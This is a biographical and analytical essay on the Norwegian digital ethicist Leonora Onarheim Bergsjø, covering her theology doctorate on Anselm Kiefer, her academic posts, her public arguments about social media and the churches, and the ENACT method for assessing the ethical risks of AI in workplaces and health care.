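# Leonora Onarheim Bergsjø: career and work in digital ethics

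## Training, doctorate and academic posts

Leonora Onarheim Bergsjø is a Norwegian researcher, teacher and public speaker who works on digital ethics. She wrote her doctoral thesis in theology at the University of Oslo, on the German artist Anselm Kiefer. She has since worked at Østfold University College and the University of Agder, both in southern Norway. She is an author of the book *Digital etikk*, led the Norwegian Council for Digital Ethics (NORDE) in 2020, and helped develop ENACT, a method for assessing the ethical risks of AI in workplaces.

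Digital ethics (*digital etikk* in Norwegian) is the study of how digital technology affects people and society, and of how people ought to design and use it. In an interview for an education conference, OEB's *Standing a Good Chance with Digital Ethics?* (2020), Bergsjø described it as analysing new technology and what it can do, then discussing how it may affect society, in order to decide how to use it. *Smartphone will change childhood; let church be involved* (Ruud, 2022) reports a looser definition she gave two years later to a journalist from Norway's Christian Press Office: understanding what is happening in the digital world and discussing what the changes mean for society and the individual. She added that the discussion should cover what people can do about the changes. Both definitions begin with finding out what the technology does.

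### The doctorate

The University of Oslo (2016) included Bergsjø's doctoral defence in that year's list for its Faculty of Theology. Her thesis was titled *Melankoli og metamorfose. En teologisk-estetisk studie av Anselm Kiefers verker* ("Melancholy and metamorphosis: a theological-aesthetic study of Anselm Kiefer's works"). The announcement gives only her name, the faculty, the degree and the title, with no abstract, examiners or day of defence, so it is good evidence of the thesis's subject but not of its argument. It also doesn't show that she received the degree, but the University of Agder's staff profile confirms that she holds the Oslo PhD.

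Kiefer was born in 1945 and studied law and Romance languages before he turned to art. He has worked in painting, photography, sculpture and books. According to the Royal Academy of Arts' *Anselm Kiefer Hon RA*, his work grew out of the question of how anyone can be an artist in the German tradition after the Holocaust, and later widened into a spiritual search that draws on myth and Jewish mysticism. Aesthetics is the philosophical study of art and sense experience, and a theological-aesthetic study applies theological questions to works of art. Kiefer's work offers plenty of material for such a study, but the title of Bergsjø's study alone does not show how she interpreted him.

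Others on the same list wrote about the fiction of the Norwegian author Olav Duun, two festivals in Ghana and the idea of a calling in urban public space, so a living painter was not an unusual subject for the faculty.

Two earlier publications on Kiefer may also be Bergsjø's, but the theological database Index Theologicus lists no author for either. *Melankoli og metamorfose* (2010), a 23-page article in the theological journal *Norsk teologisk tidsskrift*, is, according to its subtitle, a study of the relation between Kiefer's choice of materials and his intention. *God among Thorns* (2015) is a book chapter on Kiefer's 2007 work *Pietá*, whose title refers to the traditional image of Mary holding the dead Christ.

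The case that Bergsjø wrote the article is fairly strong, since it has the same main title as the thesis and discusses the same artist. The chapter shares only the artist with the thesis, but the journal ran the article under the heading "Sanselighet og transcendens" (sensoriness and transcendence), and the chapter belongs to a book called *Transcendence and Sensoriness*. The two publications probably came out of the same circle of researchers. Bergsjø is therefore a likely author of both, though neither attribution is confirmed. If the article is hers, she had been working on Kiefer for at least six years when she defended the thesis, and the relation between material and intention was one of her early questions.

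### Theologian, ethicist or philosopher

Bergsjø's doctorate is in theology, though she is sometimes called a philosopher. Ruud gives the field more exactly as systematic theology, which examines religious ideas and ethics as a connected whole, often in dialogue with philosophy. PhD stands for *philosophiae doctor* whatever the subject, and another candidate on the Oslo list sought the degree with a thesis on the Book of Hosea.

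Bergsjø teaches ethics, which belongs to philosophy as much as to theology. The University of Agder describes her research and teaching as covering digital ethics, responsible digitalisation and digital judgement, which is roughly a person's ability to act critically and responsibly with digital technology. Her profile there also mentions e-health, digital security, and religion and beliefs. None of this amounts to a degree in philosophy, so "ethicist" fits the evidence better than "philosopher".

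The February 2022 slides for Bergsjø's *Digital etikk* (2022), a talk for the Church of Norway's diocese of Borg that shares its title with the book, give an idea of the kind of ethics she teaches. They include a short exercise for groups thinking about a piece of technology. The groups first ask how it works, then how far it agrees with their organisation's core values, where the slide mentions consequence ethics, duty ethics and virtue ethics. Finally, they ask how they can use the technology for good.

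Those three theories are the standard content of an introductory ethics course. Consequence ethics judges an act by its results, duty ethics by whether it respects obligations and rights, and virtue ethics by the character it expresses or builds. Early in the talk Bergsjø asked whether "we" can use Facebook, and a parish could reach different answers depending on which theory it applied. If it judged by results, it would consider whom it reaches on Facebook and how the service affects them. If it judged by duties, it might ask whether it has any right to send its members to a company that profiles them, even if many of them benefit. If it judged by virtue, it would ask what sort of community it becomes by meeting there.

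All of that is ordinary moral philosophy, which a bank or a hospital could use just as well. The religious content of the exercise came from the values of openness, presence, renunciation and hope, which Bergsjø took from the Church of Norway's communication platform.

### From Kiefer to digital technology

Bergsjø took up digital ethics between her 2016 defence and the autumn of 2020. By 27 November 2020, when OEB published its interview with her, she was leading NORDE and answering questions as a specialist on technology in education. Three days later she was due to discuss the subject at the conference with two international colleagues, Meeri Haataja and Gry Hasselbalch. She had probably entered the field some time earlier, since people do not usually start in a field by leading its national council.

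Her reasons for moving from Kiefer's art to digital ethics are undocumented. The OEB interviewers asked her about digital skills, round-the-clock availability and the digital divide, but not about how she came to the subject. Ruud mentions her doctorate and her work in digital ethics in the same article without connecting them.

She later kept up her ties with the church. Besides the talk for the Borg diocese, she was a guest at the 2022 Faith Education Conference, where, as Ruud reported, she challenged denominations to take a larger part in the debate on digital ethics. The word "move" is therefore slightly misleading, because she changed her research subject but kept speaking to some of a theologian's usual audiences.

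### Østfold and Agder

Bergsjø was an associate professor (*førsteamanuensis*) at Østfold University College by 26 August 2022, the date of Ruud's article. In Norway, this post normally requires a doctorate and ranks below full professor. Her start date is undocumented.

At Østfold she is also a contact for the college's AI hub, which brings together research projects and teaching on AI, from undergraduate courses to doctoral work. The Faculty of Computer Science, Engineering and Economics hosts the hub, and its research areas range from robotics and energy technology to the ethical and societal implications of AI systems, the area closest to her own. The college gives two e-mail addresses for the hub, hers and Stefano Nichele's, but lists no title or duties beside hers, so she might help to run the hub or might only answer enquiries. The hub's page is undated, as is Østfold University College's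 *Maintaining trust in a new era of generative AI*, a notice that describes her ENACT research as current work and mentions her op-eds, podcasts and lectures.

Bergsjø's connection with the University of Agder goes back at least to 11 August 2023, when the university last updated her profile, which gives no job title. The description of an undated webinar from the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research, *What is right and wrong in digital remote care?*, lists her as an associate professor at both Østfold University College and the University of Agder, where she was based at the Centre for e-health. At the time she was leading the ethics work in a project on rehabilitation for heart patients. Norwegian academics often combine a main post with a part-time one, but it is unclear which of the two was her main post.

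In 2026 she is probably at Agder. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) page *Research group for AI, ethics and philosophy* lists her in Agder's Department of Religion, Philosophy and History. The page advertises a workshop in October 2026, but its membership list may be older than the rest of the page.

The journal article *Ethical risk assessment of AI in practice* (Murashova, Bergsjø and colleagues, August 2026) supports the same reading. Its publication record lists Agder and Østfold among the affiliations but doesn't match institutions to the five authors. Bergsjø is the only one of the five whom other sources connect to Agder, so that affiliation is very probably hers. The article is weak evidence that she still has a post at Østfold, because the first author, Natalia Murashova, works there according to NTNU, which is enough to explain the Østfold affiliation. Bergsjø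 may have kept her Østfold post or given it up, and no end date is documented for her post at either institution.

### The NTNU question

Bergsjø is a member of NTNU's research group on AI, ethics and philosophy, which brings together philosophers, social scientists and technologists. This membership gives reports of an NTNU affiliation a real but weak basis, since members need not be employed by the university. NTNU's list of ordinary members gives a university contact address for everyone except Bergsjø and Murashova, who are listed with Agder and Østfold, so the group evidently takes members from outside.

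The best evidence that Bergsjø was affiliated with NTNU is a conference paper by the same five authors, Murashova, Lindblom and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Risk Assessment of AI in Practice Methodology*. Its affiliations include NTNU and Østfold, but not Agder. If the Agder affiliation in 2026 was Bergsjø's, she must have signed the 2025 paper from another institution, possibly NTNU. Østfold is the simpler explanation, because she already had a post there in 2022, and the NTNU affiliation could then belong to any of her four co-authors. The 2026 article does not list NTNU, but its list ends with "other institutions", so it doesn't quite rule NTNU out.

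Bergsjø could also have met colleagues at NTNU without working there. In 2020, the year she led NORDE, NORDE and NTNU were research partners in a project on digital threats in the defence sector. According to the Research Council of Norway, NTNU and Østfold University College take part in ENACT as separate research institutions, while Agder and NORDE have seats in the project's expert group. Bergsjø had connections to Østfold, Agder and NORDE, so a place in an NTNU research group would not be surprising. There is no good evidence that she has held a post at the university.

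## Her argument about digital technology and her part in Norwegian debate

In public debate, Bergsjø mainly argues that digital services are not ethically neutral. She made this argument most fully in August 2022, when Ruud interviewed her about children, social media and the church. She called the digital world "charged" and said people have to understand this to use it well.

The claim contradicts a common view that a tool is only as good or bad as whoever uses it. That view more or less fits the telephone, which carries kind and cruel messages equally well, but it fits social media badly because the company that runs the service also decides which messages reach whom. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all use algorithms to pick and rank posts for each user, and human moderators hold back some of the rest. Somebody has to decide what the algorithms should favour and what the moderators should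 hide, and those decisions involve values, whether or not anyone at the company thinks of them that way.

### The TikTok example

Bergsjø illustrated this with TikTok. She told Ruud that parents can't find out what their child sees there by opening an account, because the app will show them something very different. She also said that the algorithms and the moderators both limit content from people with disabilities and from overweight and otherwise marginalised children. Children then see an idealised, censored world, which she expected to affect how they perceive reality and how varied they think people are.

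The example works well because no user does anything wrong; the child only watches videos, and nobody posts anything cruel. If there is harm, it comes from what the service leaves out, so someone who sees technology as a neutral tool cannot blame the harm on misuse.

The example is weaker as evidence. Ruud's article gives no source for the claim about moderators, and the claim is also hard to check. If everyone's feed is different, a single account cannot show what TikTok hides from children in general, and some children may see plenty of disabled people. Checking the claim would require comparing many accounts or obtaining the company's instructions to its moderators. Bergsjø had called for more transparent systems two years earlier. That demand is more important to her argument than it looks, because without transparency parents and children have to discuss a selection that neither of them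 can see.

Bergsjø said that the church had left digital ethics to commercial companies, and that nobody should assume their services support the values "we" want to promote. Ruud wrote that profit is these companies' main motive, and cited Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. Haugen had revealed that the company knew its algorithms were giving young girls a negative self-image, and told the US Senate that management knew how to make Facebook and Instagram safer but put profits first.

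The article doesn't explain how hiding disabled children would make money for TikTok. Perhaps the company expects idealised faces to keep people watching. Moderators might also hold back such videos to spare the children abuse in the comments. The effect on viewers would be the same, so Bergsjø's claim about neutrality would still hold even if profit explains less than the article suggests. The motive does affect the remedy, because a company is easier to persuade if it has made a well-meant mistake than if it profits from the problem.

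Bergsjø listed the dangers more bluntly in the slides for her talk to the diocese of Borg, six months before the interview. She wrote that algorithms know us and can exploit our weaknesses. She also wrote that companies use "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a large button for accepting tracking and a tiny one for refusing it. Another danger on her list was that power goes to actors outside democratic control, and she added, with a question mark, that their values may be different.

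She also paired *personvern* (the protection of privacy) with *samfunnsvern* (the protection of society). Her slides link the profiling of individuals with conspiracy theories, fake news and manipulation, which explains the pairing. A company that profiles a man to sell him shoes affects his privacy, but someone who uses the same profile to send him a conspiracy theory he is likely to believe also affects everyone who votes in the same election.

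### Better users or better systems

In the OEB interview of November 2020, two staff members of Skills Norway, a public agency for adult learning, asked Bergsjø whether she would choose to educate users or fix the product in a perfect world. She refused to choose, answering that users need stronger digital skills and that the systems should also become more transparent, easier to understand and more ethical.

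She didn't argue the point at length, but her later TikTok example supports it. A parent with excellent digital skills knows that software is choosing the child's videos but still can't see what it has left out. A fully open system wouldn't help much if the parent had never thought to ask. Bergsjø said there were many ways to make systems more ethical but kept them for her conference session, so the interview gives designers that goal without describing how to reach it.

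The interview was in the first year of the pandemic, when schools and universities had hurriedly moved teaching online. The interviewers suggested that most countries already had digital ethics in the curriculum. "Is it, really?" she replied. Her impression was that there is too little training in ethical reflection on new technology. She gave no figures, and any would be hard to produce without agreeing on what counts as reflection. Pupils can, for instance, learn rules about passwords and polite comments without practising how to ask what a new service is for and who gains from it.

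She was firmer about working hours. Many people think they should be available around the clock because technology now makes it possible. Bergsjø said that being online and reacting to notifications all the time is bad for our health, and that it would be unethical to expect it of anyone. This pressure can arise without a hidden algorithm, and it can come from an employer or a colleague as easily as from a technology company. Her idea of digital ethics therefore extends beyond criticism of social media to habits that people slide into because a device allows them.

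Her remedy for children in 2022 was for adults to sit with them, discuss what they see on the screen and question what they don't see. Adults can question what is missing without special access to TikTok, by asking a child which classmates never seem to have anyone like them in the videos.

Ruud's article also cites surveys for the Norwegian Media Authority, in which people under 30 and people over 60 were overrepresented among those with a low critical understanding of media. This counts against the idea that young people understand digital media best because they grew up with it. It gives some support to Bergsjø's advice, since many parents are between 30 and 60, but it doesn't show that the conversations work.

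### The churches and the diocese of Borg

Bergsjø was especially critical of the churches. She told Ruud that organisers of conferences on digital questions had for several years wanted the denominations to attend, alongside people from business, politics and interest groups, but that the denominations had largely stayed away. She saw the beginnings of a change, but wanted more of their leaders to think systematically about the subject rather than leave it to those who work directly with children and young people.

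According to Ruud, Bergsjø argues that the church should not now leave ethics to companies, because it was a driving force for the values on which society, democracy and human rights rest. Some historians would dispute this historical claim, but her argument hardly depends on it. A church has many members, regular meetings and staff who already talk with families, which would all be useful for a public discussion of smartphones.

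She said the churches should first reflect on why and how they use social media. She then wanted them to take a clear position in public. She did not tell them to leave social media.

Her talk to the diocese of Borg in February 2022, subtitled "Mer himmel i den digitale verden?" ("More heaven in the digital world?"), was a more practical version of the same challenge. On an early slide she put use, missed use and misuse side by side. Missed use presumably means failing to use a technology that would have done some good, in which case a parish can also make a mistake by avoiding a technology. She then asked how people can make good use of the possibilities that fast technology and slow regulation create.

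Her recommendations began by defining "responsible" as lawful, ethical and secure, so obeying the law is only part of acting responsibly. The same point appears in the description of her health-care webinar for the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research: "Yes, it's legal. But is it wise?"

She also advised the diocese to "operationalise" its core values, which means working out what kinds of action agree with each value and how the diocese would notice that it was moving away from that value. She took the values from the Church of Norway's communication platform. Under openness, for example, the Church promises people a community regardless of their level of functioning. If Bergsjø is right about how TikTok treats disabled people, a parish that took this promise seriously would have a definite complaint against the app.

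Other values on the list conflict with each other. Presence includes being present in the channels of a media society, which is a reason to be on Facebook. Renunciation includes being a counterculture to consumer society, which is a reason to stay off a service funded by advertising. Bergsjø does not say in her slides which value should take priority, but one of her recommendations resolves part of the conflict. She advised the church to meet people who are already in the digital world and not to bring people there. On that advice, a parish could answer questions on Facebook but shouldn't require people to have an account to join the choir.

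She also recommended smart design that does not manipulate, and asked when and how the church can support "the smallest and weakest" where algorithms are in control. She ended the list by inviting the audience to add to it.

By August her tone had changed a little. She told Ruud that the church did not have to be a counterculture, only a clear voice for good ethics. The change may be smaller than it seems, because the platform's phrase is about consumer society, while in the interview she was describing the church's role in public debate.

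### NORDE

Bergsjø gave the 2020 interview as leader of NORDE, the Norwegian Council for Digital Ethics. Brønnøysundregistrene's *Norsk råd for digital etikk*, the entry in Norway's official register of organisations, lists NORDE as an Oslo association in a category for interest organisations, though its name could suggest a government body. It can advise and criticise, but it has no public authority over companies.

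According to its own description on the commercial data site 21st.ai, NORDE (*Norsk råd for digital etikk*) arranges workshops, case work and conferences, and offers expert help on AI, ethical guidelines, technology development and digital threats. The site lists no employees and an income of 1,800 kroner in 2021 and 3,600 in 2022, or a few hundred dollars a year.

The same site dates NORDE's formation to 30 April 2021, five months after OEB introduced Bergsjø as NORDE's leader. The members most likely worked informally at first and registered the association later. Its founders are undocumented, as are the dates when Bergsjø took over and stepped down.

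Bergsjø may have led NORDE for some years. The site lists the board as of July 2023 by initials only. The chair is "LO", which would fit Leonora Onarheim, and one member is "EM", which would fit Eirin Marie Evjen, the contact person in the official register. If the initials come from people's first two names, Bergsjø was probably still chair in 2023. The initials are weak evidence, however, and the only firm date for her leadership is November 2020.

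The digital rights organisation Elektronisk Forpost Norge (EFN) names its board member Michael Puntschuh as another member of NORDE. He is a social scientist who gives talks and workshops on the EU's AI Act and on algorithmic discrimination. NORDE therefore included someone from digital rights campaigning as well as university ethicists.

The 2020 defence project that NORDE took part in was called "Digital Threats in the Defence Sector. A Threat to Democracy", and the Norwegian defence department funded it. NTNU lists no role for Bergsjø. Her profile at the University of Agder (UiA) includes digital security among her subjects, so she could have contributed, but there is no evidence that she did. A related project on the ethics of digital competence in the defence sector followed in 2021, but NTNU lists only itself and the peace research institute PRIO as partners.

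NORDE was still active in February 2026, when Forbrukerrådet (2026), Norway's consumer council, listed it as a signatory alongside Amnesty International Norway, UNICEF Norway and several trade unions. The list doesn't include the text they signed. Bergsjø is not among the individual signatories, so the list is not evidence of her own views.

### The book and the bank's advertisement

The book *Digital etikk* probably came out in 2019 from the academic publisher Universitetsforlaget, with Håkon Bergsjø as co-author, but these details are not firmly confirmed. Her UiA profile lists big data, algorithms and AI among her subjects but doesn't mention the book. If the date is right, she was writing about digital ethics at least a year before the OEB interview. The interviews and the Borg slides are a safer guide to her argument than guesses about the book's contents.

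Bergsjø has also spoken publicly about generative AI, which produces text or images on request. NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster, reported that the bank SpareBank 1 Østlandet had apologised for using an AI-generated advertisement. Østfold University College presented the story as one of her contributions to public debate, under a headline about maintaining trust. The college's notice does not quote her, so her view of the bank's conduct is unclear. The college's news list also includes an interview she gave to the national news for a feature on AI-generated images, probably for the same story. The list has no dates, but an item about a 2024 prize suggests the interview took place around then.

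Both of her long interviews came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and she did not discuss AI legislation or more advanced AI in either. The closest she came was a remark in the Borg slides about slow regulation. She may have taken a position since then in the op-eds, podcasts and lectures that the college mentions but doesn't list.

### Whether discussion can change a company

Bergsjø told Ruud that the most important thing in digital ethics is the conversation in which people try to understand what is happening and what they can do about it. But a company can ignore that conversation. If Haugen was right, Facebook's management already knew about the harm and how to reduce it, so a better-informed public would tell them nothing new.

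In the OEB interview, Bergsjø brought up people who say that privacy is dead, that multinational companies already have too much power and that ordinary people can't change anything. She called herself an "optimist by choice", hoped that these people were wrong and planned to work hard to show it. Her reply is honest but gives no reason to expect success. In her defence, one can add only that such pessimism tends to confirm itself, because people who are sure that nothing will change don't try to change it.

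She gave a better answer in 2022, when she said that if the churches took a clear position in public, "you can ask for the services to be better". One parent who complains to TikTok has almost no influence, but a church or a consumer council speaks for many users, and politicians and journalists may listen to it even if the company doesn't. Discussion among users would then help prepare organisations to put pressure on the company.

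She did not explain why the company would agree. She did not think the churches necessarily had to leave the platforms, and a company has less reason to please customers who will stay anyway. Laws are the usual way to force a company to change, but the Borg recommendations do not mention new laws. This may only be because they were written for a diocese, which can change its own use of Facebook much sooner than it can change Norwegian law.

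The bank's apology slightly supports her argument, whatever prompted it, because the company publicly admitted that it had used AI badly. But a bank depends on its customers' trust and loses very little by giving up one advertisement. Facebook would lose much more by changing an algorithm that keeps people on the service.

Discussion can also end in a document that nobody uses. Liland (2026) pointed out in the opinion piece *Etiske retningslinjer for kunstig intelligens ser ikke ut til å fungere* ("Ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence do not seem to work") that organisations had produced hundreds of such guidelines in ten years, and wrote that research suggests they have had a limited effect. This is a problem for NORDE, which offers help with ethical guidelines. It is less of a problem for Bergsjø's advice to the diocese, because an organisation that has written down what would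 count as drifting from its values has at least some way to notice when it does.

No critic appears to have put these objections to Bergsjø in print. The objections are most serious where the people holding the discussion have no control over the technology. A parish can decide what to post on its own page, but it can't change how Facebook ranks the posts. An employer deciding whether to buy an AI system is in a much stronger position, because it can decline to buy it.

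## Assessing the ethical risks of AI in workplaces and health care

An employer that is free to decline an AI system still has to decide whether to use it, and ethical guidelines are often little help. A guideline may require AI to be fair and transparent, but a caseworker reading a machine-written summary of someone's benefit claim needs to know what to check, whom to tell if something looks wrong and whether the claimant should know how the summary was produced. According to the Research Council of Norway, workplaces mostly handle such questions through guidelines that are too general and abstract to be of much practical use.

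ENACT is an attempt to close this gap. It is both a research project on the ethical risk assessment of AI and the method that came out of it. In their 2026 article, Murashova and colleagues write that they developed the method because there are plenty of established principles but few practical approaches that let people from different fields assess an AI system together.

### The project and its partners

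The Research Council gave ENACT 12 million kroner, a little over a million dollars, for three years, according to *Funding Granted for Ethical AI*, a press release from Medsensio, one of the partner companies. The release is dated 1 February with no year, but it is probably from 2023 or 2024, because the researchers published a paper on the project's first phase in 2025 and the proposed method in August 2026.

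Five organisations agreed to test the method: NAV, which runs Norway's welfare and employment services; the bank DNB; the postal service Posten; the education company Hypatia Learning; and Medsensio, which works on medical AI. The researchers came from SINTEF, a large independent research institute, and from NTNU, the University of Oslo and Østfold University College. University College London and Imperial College London also took part, though the Research Council places them in an expert group and Østfold counts them in the project group.

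Østfold University College's *Research projects* names Bergsjø as the project leader. In it, she said that AI increasingly affects people's lives, so its use has to be "ethically justifiable for the society we want to live in". Medsensio describes the project as rooted in NORDE, the council she led in 2020, so the idea probably came from her work there.

The method is joint work. Murashova is the first author of both papers, and Bergsjø's other co-authors are Diana Saplacan Lindblom, Aida Omerovic and Heidi Elisabeth Iuell Dahl. Their individual contributions are undocumented. A second record of the 2025 paper lists "various Norwegian companies and organisations" among the affiliations and, unlike the first record, omits NTNU.

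### From principles to workplace rules

The researchers used design-based research, an approach common in education. They developed the method with the people who would use it and tested it in real workplaces. The 2026 article sets out three steps for an assessment, but its abstract doesn't name them. The Research Council's project description gives the planned order of work, though the finished steps may follow it only roughly.

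Under that plan, the researchers first find out how well developers, managers and other employees understand ethics and AI. These employees then take part in training that starts from international guidelines such as ALTAI, an EU expert group's checklist for trustworthy AI, which includes requirements such as human oversight, privacy and accountability. The participants add ethical problems from their own work, so employees at a bank would discuss different problems from those at a hospital.

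The participants then describe and model these problems together as dilemmas. Every item on an ordinary risk list is something to reduce, but in a dilemma two values conflict, and reducing one risk may increase another. A bank that tells customers exactly how its software detects fraud is being transparent, but it also helps fraudsters. ALTAI covers both transparency and security, but the bank can't use a checklist to settle how much of one to give up for the other.

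Finally, the participants use the risks to write practical guidelines that fit into the organisation's management system for AI. The project also aims to give each organisation a fixed way to decide ethical questions about AI and document the decisions, since the discussion could otherwise easily end with the workshop.

Murashova and colleagues developed and tested four aspects of the method with the partners: format, structure, scope and support tools. In the ordinary sense of these words, format is how people meet, such as in one long workshop or several short ones, and structure is the order in which they discuss things. Scope is what they assess, which could be a chatbot alone or also the jobs it changes. Support tools are aids such as templates and diagrams. Scope may well affect the result most, because a group that assesses only the software could approve it without discussing the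 employees it replaces.

### CORAS and the Story Dialog Method

In the first phase, Murashova and colleagues drew on two methods, CORAS and the Story Dialog Method. CORAS, which SINTEF researchers helped develop in the early 2000s, uses diagrams to analyse security risks. Ronald Labonte and Joan Feather developed the Story Dialog Method in Canada in the 1990s so that health promotion practitioners could learn from each other's experience.

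A CORAS analysis begins with what the organisation wants to protect, which the method calls assets. The group then draws how each asset could be harmed. For example, a hospital may want to keep its patient lists confidential. The threat is a tired nurse, and the vulnerability is an e-mail program that fills in addresses automatically. If the nurse picks the wrong address, a stranger receives the list, which is the unwanted incident. The group estimates how likely the incident is and how serious it would be, decides whether the risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, looks for a treatment, such as turning off the automatic addresses.

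In the Story Dialog Method, someone tells a story about an event from their own work, and the others discuss it through questions about what happened, why it happened, what it means and what to do now. They write down their insights and sort them into themes, which they can compare with those from other stories.

CORAS and storytelling make up for each other's weaknesses. CORAS is good at tracing how harm happens, but only to assets that someone has thought to list. Confidentiality is an obvious asset, but an employee's pride in doing a job properly is easy to forget until someone tells a story about losing it. A group can tell stories without deciding anything, though, and a CORAS diagram with an empty space for the risk treatment makes that harder.

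CORAS suits ethical risks least well where it calls for estimates. Nobody can count lost dignity the way a hospital can count the e-mails that went astray last year. Murashova and colleagues describe ENACT as a qualitative assessment, which avoids false precision but leaves a group without a simple way to rank a small but frequent indignity against a rare disaster.

### An invented example

This illustrative case does not come from ENACT or its partners. A parcel company wants to buy AI software that plans its drivers' routes. The software records how long each stop takes and uses the times to improve the next day's plan. The company brings together two drivers, their manager, a developer from the supplier and a safety representative. They start from the company's guidelines, which require AI to be "fair" and to "respect employees".

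One driver says that every Thursday she carries a heavy parcel up three flights of stairs for an elderly man, which takes six minutes longer than leaving it in the hall. Nobody has ever complained, but the new software would record her as six minutes slower than her colleagues.

The group can now draw the risk. The assets are fair treatment of drivers and decent service to customers who need help. The vulnerability is that the software records how long a stop takes but not why. A manager in a hurry reads the figures as a measure of effort, so the driver starts leaving the parcel in the hall. This happens even though nobody has broken a rule and the software has worked as the supplier promised.

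The group then states the dilemma: the company needs accurate times to plan routes drivers can finish, but collecting them makes it easier to punish drivers for being helpful. Deleting the times would protect drivers from unfair comparison but give them worse routes. The group settles on three rules. The company will use the times for planning and not to evaluate individuals, drivers can mark a stop as "customer needed help", and the safety representative will check after three months whether managers are following the rules.

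"Fair" now describes something people can see a manager fail to do. The rules would also have been easy to write without a workshop if anyone had known about the stairs.

### Three difficulties from the first phase

Murashova and colleagues drew three lessons from using CORAS and the Story Dialog Method. They also discussed three design issues, which probably overlap with the lessons: work across sectors, the method's flexibility, and power relations.

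Work across sectors is difficult because a word like "consent" can describe very different situations. A customer who dislikes how DNB uses AI can change banks, but someone who depends on NAV for benefits can't go to another welfare service. Consent therefore means less at NAV, and a rule that works well for the bank could be too weak for NAV.

A flexible method can allow for such differences, but its results are harder to compare. If two organisations assess the same software and only one finds a serious risk, the reason could be that they use the software differently or that different people took part in the assessments.

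Power relations are the hardest of the three to deal with. In the invented example, the discussion depends on a driver admitting in front of her manager that she regularly takes longer than she has to. Many people would keep quiet. The company could hold separate sessions or collect stories anonymously, but then the manager would not hear the driver explain herself, which may be what would change the manager's mind. Even after a frank discussion, the manager makes the final decision, so the "employee-driven innovation" in the Research Council's description can go only as far as the employer allows.

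### Evidence so far

Murashova and colleagues concluded in 2025 that organisations can feasibly assess the ethical risks of AI in practice, but no one appears to have measured whether ENACT leads to better decisions or less harm.

Neither paper's abstract gives the number of workshops or participants, so it is hard to judge how widely even the feasibility finding applies. The partners were also unusually favourable test cases, because they had volunteered and had researchers to help them. A small company that has to run the assessment alone, with a supplier waiting for an answer, might not finish it.

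A better test would follow similar AI purchases in organisations with and without ENACT. Researchers could record how often an assessment changed the system or stopped the purchase, and ask employees a year later whether anyone still used the guidelines. If assessments never changed a system or stopped a purchase, that would be a bad sign, even if participants had enjoyed them.

The partners' motives make such a test more important. Medsensio's chief medical officer, Markus Kreutzer Johnsen, expected the project to improve the company's ethical work and "enhance the company's reputation" as a responsible business. Both aims are reasonable, but a company gets the reputation by taking part, whether or not it changes its products. The press release also promised a tool to "guarantee" that digital solutions meet ethical standards, but discussion among employees cannot guarantee this.

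Liland's complaint that ethical guidelines have had little effect applies to ENACT too, because its assessments are meant to produce guidelines. These guidelines should at least be more specific, and the people who have to follow them will have helped to write them. It is reasonable to expect them to work better than a list of principles from head office, but this has not yet been shown.

### Ethical AI literacy

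An assessment also depends on whether the participants can recognise ethical problems. The ENACT researchers planned to study this ability, which they call ethical AI literacy, among developers, managers, users and students, and to develop a training programme and a course on it.

Measuring the ability requires a definition, but existing definitions of AI literacy were of little use. Petersen, Bergsjø and Mikalef (2025), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence Literacy*, found that these definitions tended to repeat high-level principles and varied widely in what they counted as ethics. None fully described the skills people need to reason about ethical problems with AI and act on them.

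The three researchers built a new definition in four stages. They reviewed how the literature on AI literacy describes ethics and collected possible components. They then sorted and assessed the components, wrote a preliminary definition and refined it. The work is conceptual, so it doesn't show how literate any group of employees is or whether training helps.

The emphasis on acting is sensible. An employee could get full marks in a test on fairness and privacy and still not notice that a route planner raises a question of fairness. Another might notice but have no idea whom to tell. Training can help the first employee, but the second needs an employer with a clear procedure, which is why the project combined training with rules for how organisations make decisions.

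If researchers turn the definition into a reliable test, they could give it before and after ENACT training. Comparing scores would be easier than measuring harm, though a higher score would be only indirect evidence of better decisions.

### Digital heart rehabilitation

Bergsjø has worked on similar questions in the health project eCardiacRehab (*eHjerteRehab* in Norwegian), where she leads the work on ethics. eCardiacRehab is a 12-week digital rehabilitation programme for patients who have had coronary angioplasty, a procedure that widens narrowed arteries in the heart. Professor Tone M. Norekvål leads the project, which runs from 2021 to 2027 with a budget of 33 million kroner, according to Helse Bergen, the public hospital trust for the Bergen area. Trond Røed Pettersen, a specialist nurse and researcher, coordinates it.

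Rehabilitation reduces deaths and readmissions among heart patients, but only about 14 per cent take part nationally, according to Helse Bergen's *Testing of live training in eCardiacRehab* (2024). Patients can follow the digital programme from their living rooms and join live exercise sessions on a screen.

Bergsjø and Pettersen used the project as their example in a 2024 webinar on digital home monitoring. The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research introduced the webinar with the question "Yes, it's legal. But is it wise?" A hospital can obtain consent, store data securely and follow every regulation, and still offer patients something that serves them badly.

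In its description, the centre also asks whether this is the way "we" want health care to go and whether the technology supports the goals of a good society. A patient's consent can't settle those questions. A woman may be glad to exercise at home, but her agreement doesn't cover the hospital later closing its exercise group because the digital version is cheaper, which would affect patients who never agreed to anything.

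The description also mentions weighing a health technology's safety against security and freedom. "Security" here is probably a translation of *trygghet*, the feeling of being safe, which Norwegian distinguishes more clearly than English does from *sikkerhet*, which covers technical safety.

Exercise at home shows that the three do not always occur together. A physiotherapist who can see the patients on camera may notice that someone is unwell, which makes the session safer. Some patients will feel more secure because she is watching, but others will hate having a camera in the living room. Norekvål says that patients can follow the programme at any time. This freedom is much of its appeal, but nobody is likely to be watching a patient who exercises at eleven at night.

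Medication raises a similar problem. In Helse Bergen's *Kick off for the eCardiacRehab project*, Pettersen, who studies whether heart patients take their medicines, points out that medicines don't work in patients who don't take them. At the same event, Bergsjø led the audience through a thought experiment on digital ethics. An app could just remind patients to take their pills, or it could also tell the nurse when they forget. The second version might save lives, but some patients would start lying to it. The project's researchers write in *Co-Creation and Usability Testing of a Digital Cardiac Rehabilitation Program (eCardiacRehab)* that they want patients and clinicians to share decisions, which suggests letting each patient choose between the two versions.

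With participation at 14 per cent, the realistic alternative to digital rehabilitation is often no rehabilitation. A hospital that rejected the programme because of the camera might protect its patients' privacy, but more of them might have another heart attack. Bergsjø warned the diocese of Borg about the same kind of "missed use", though much less was at stake there.

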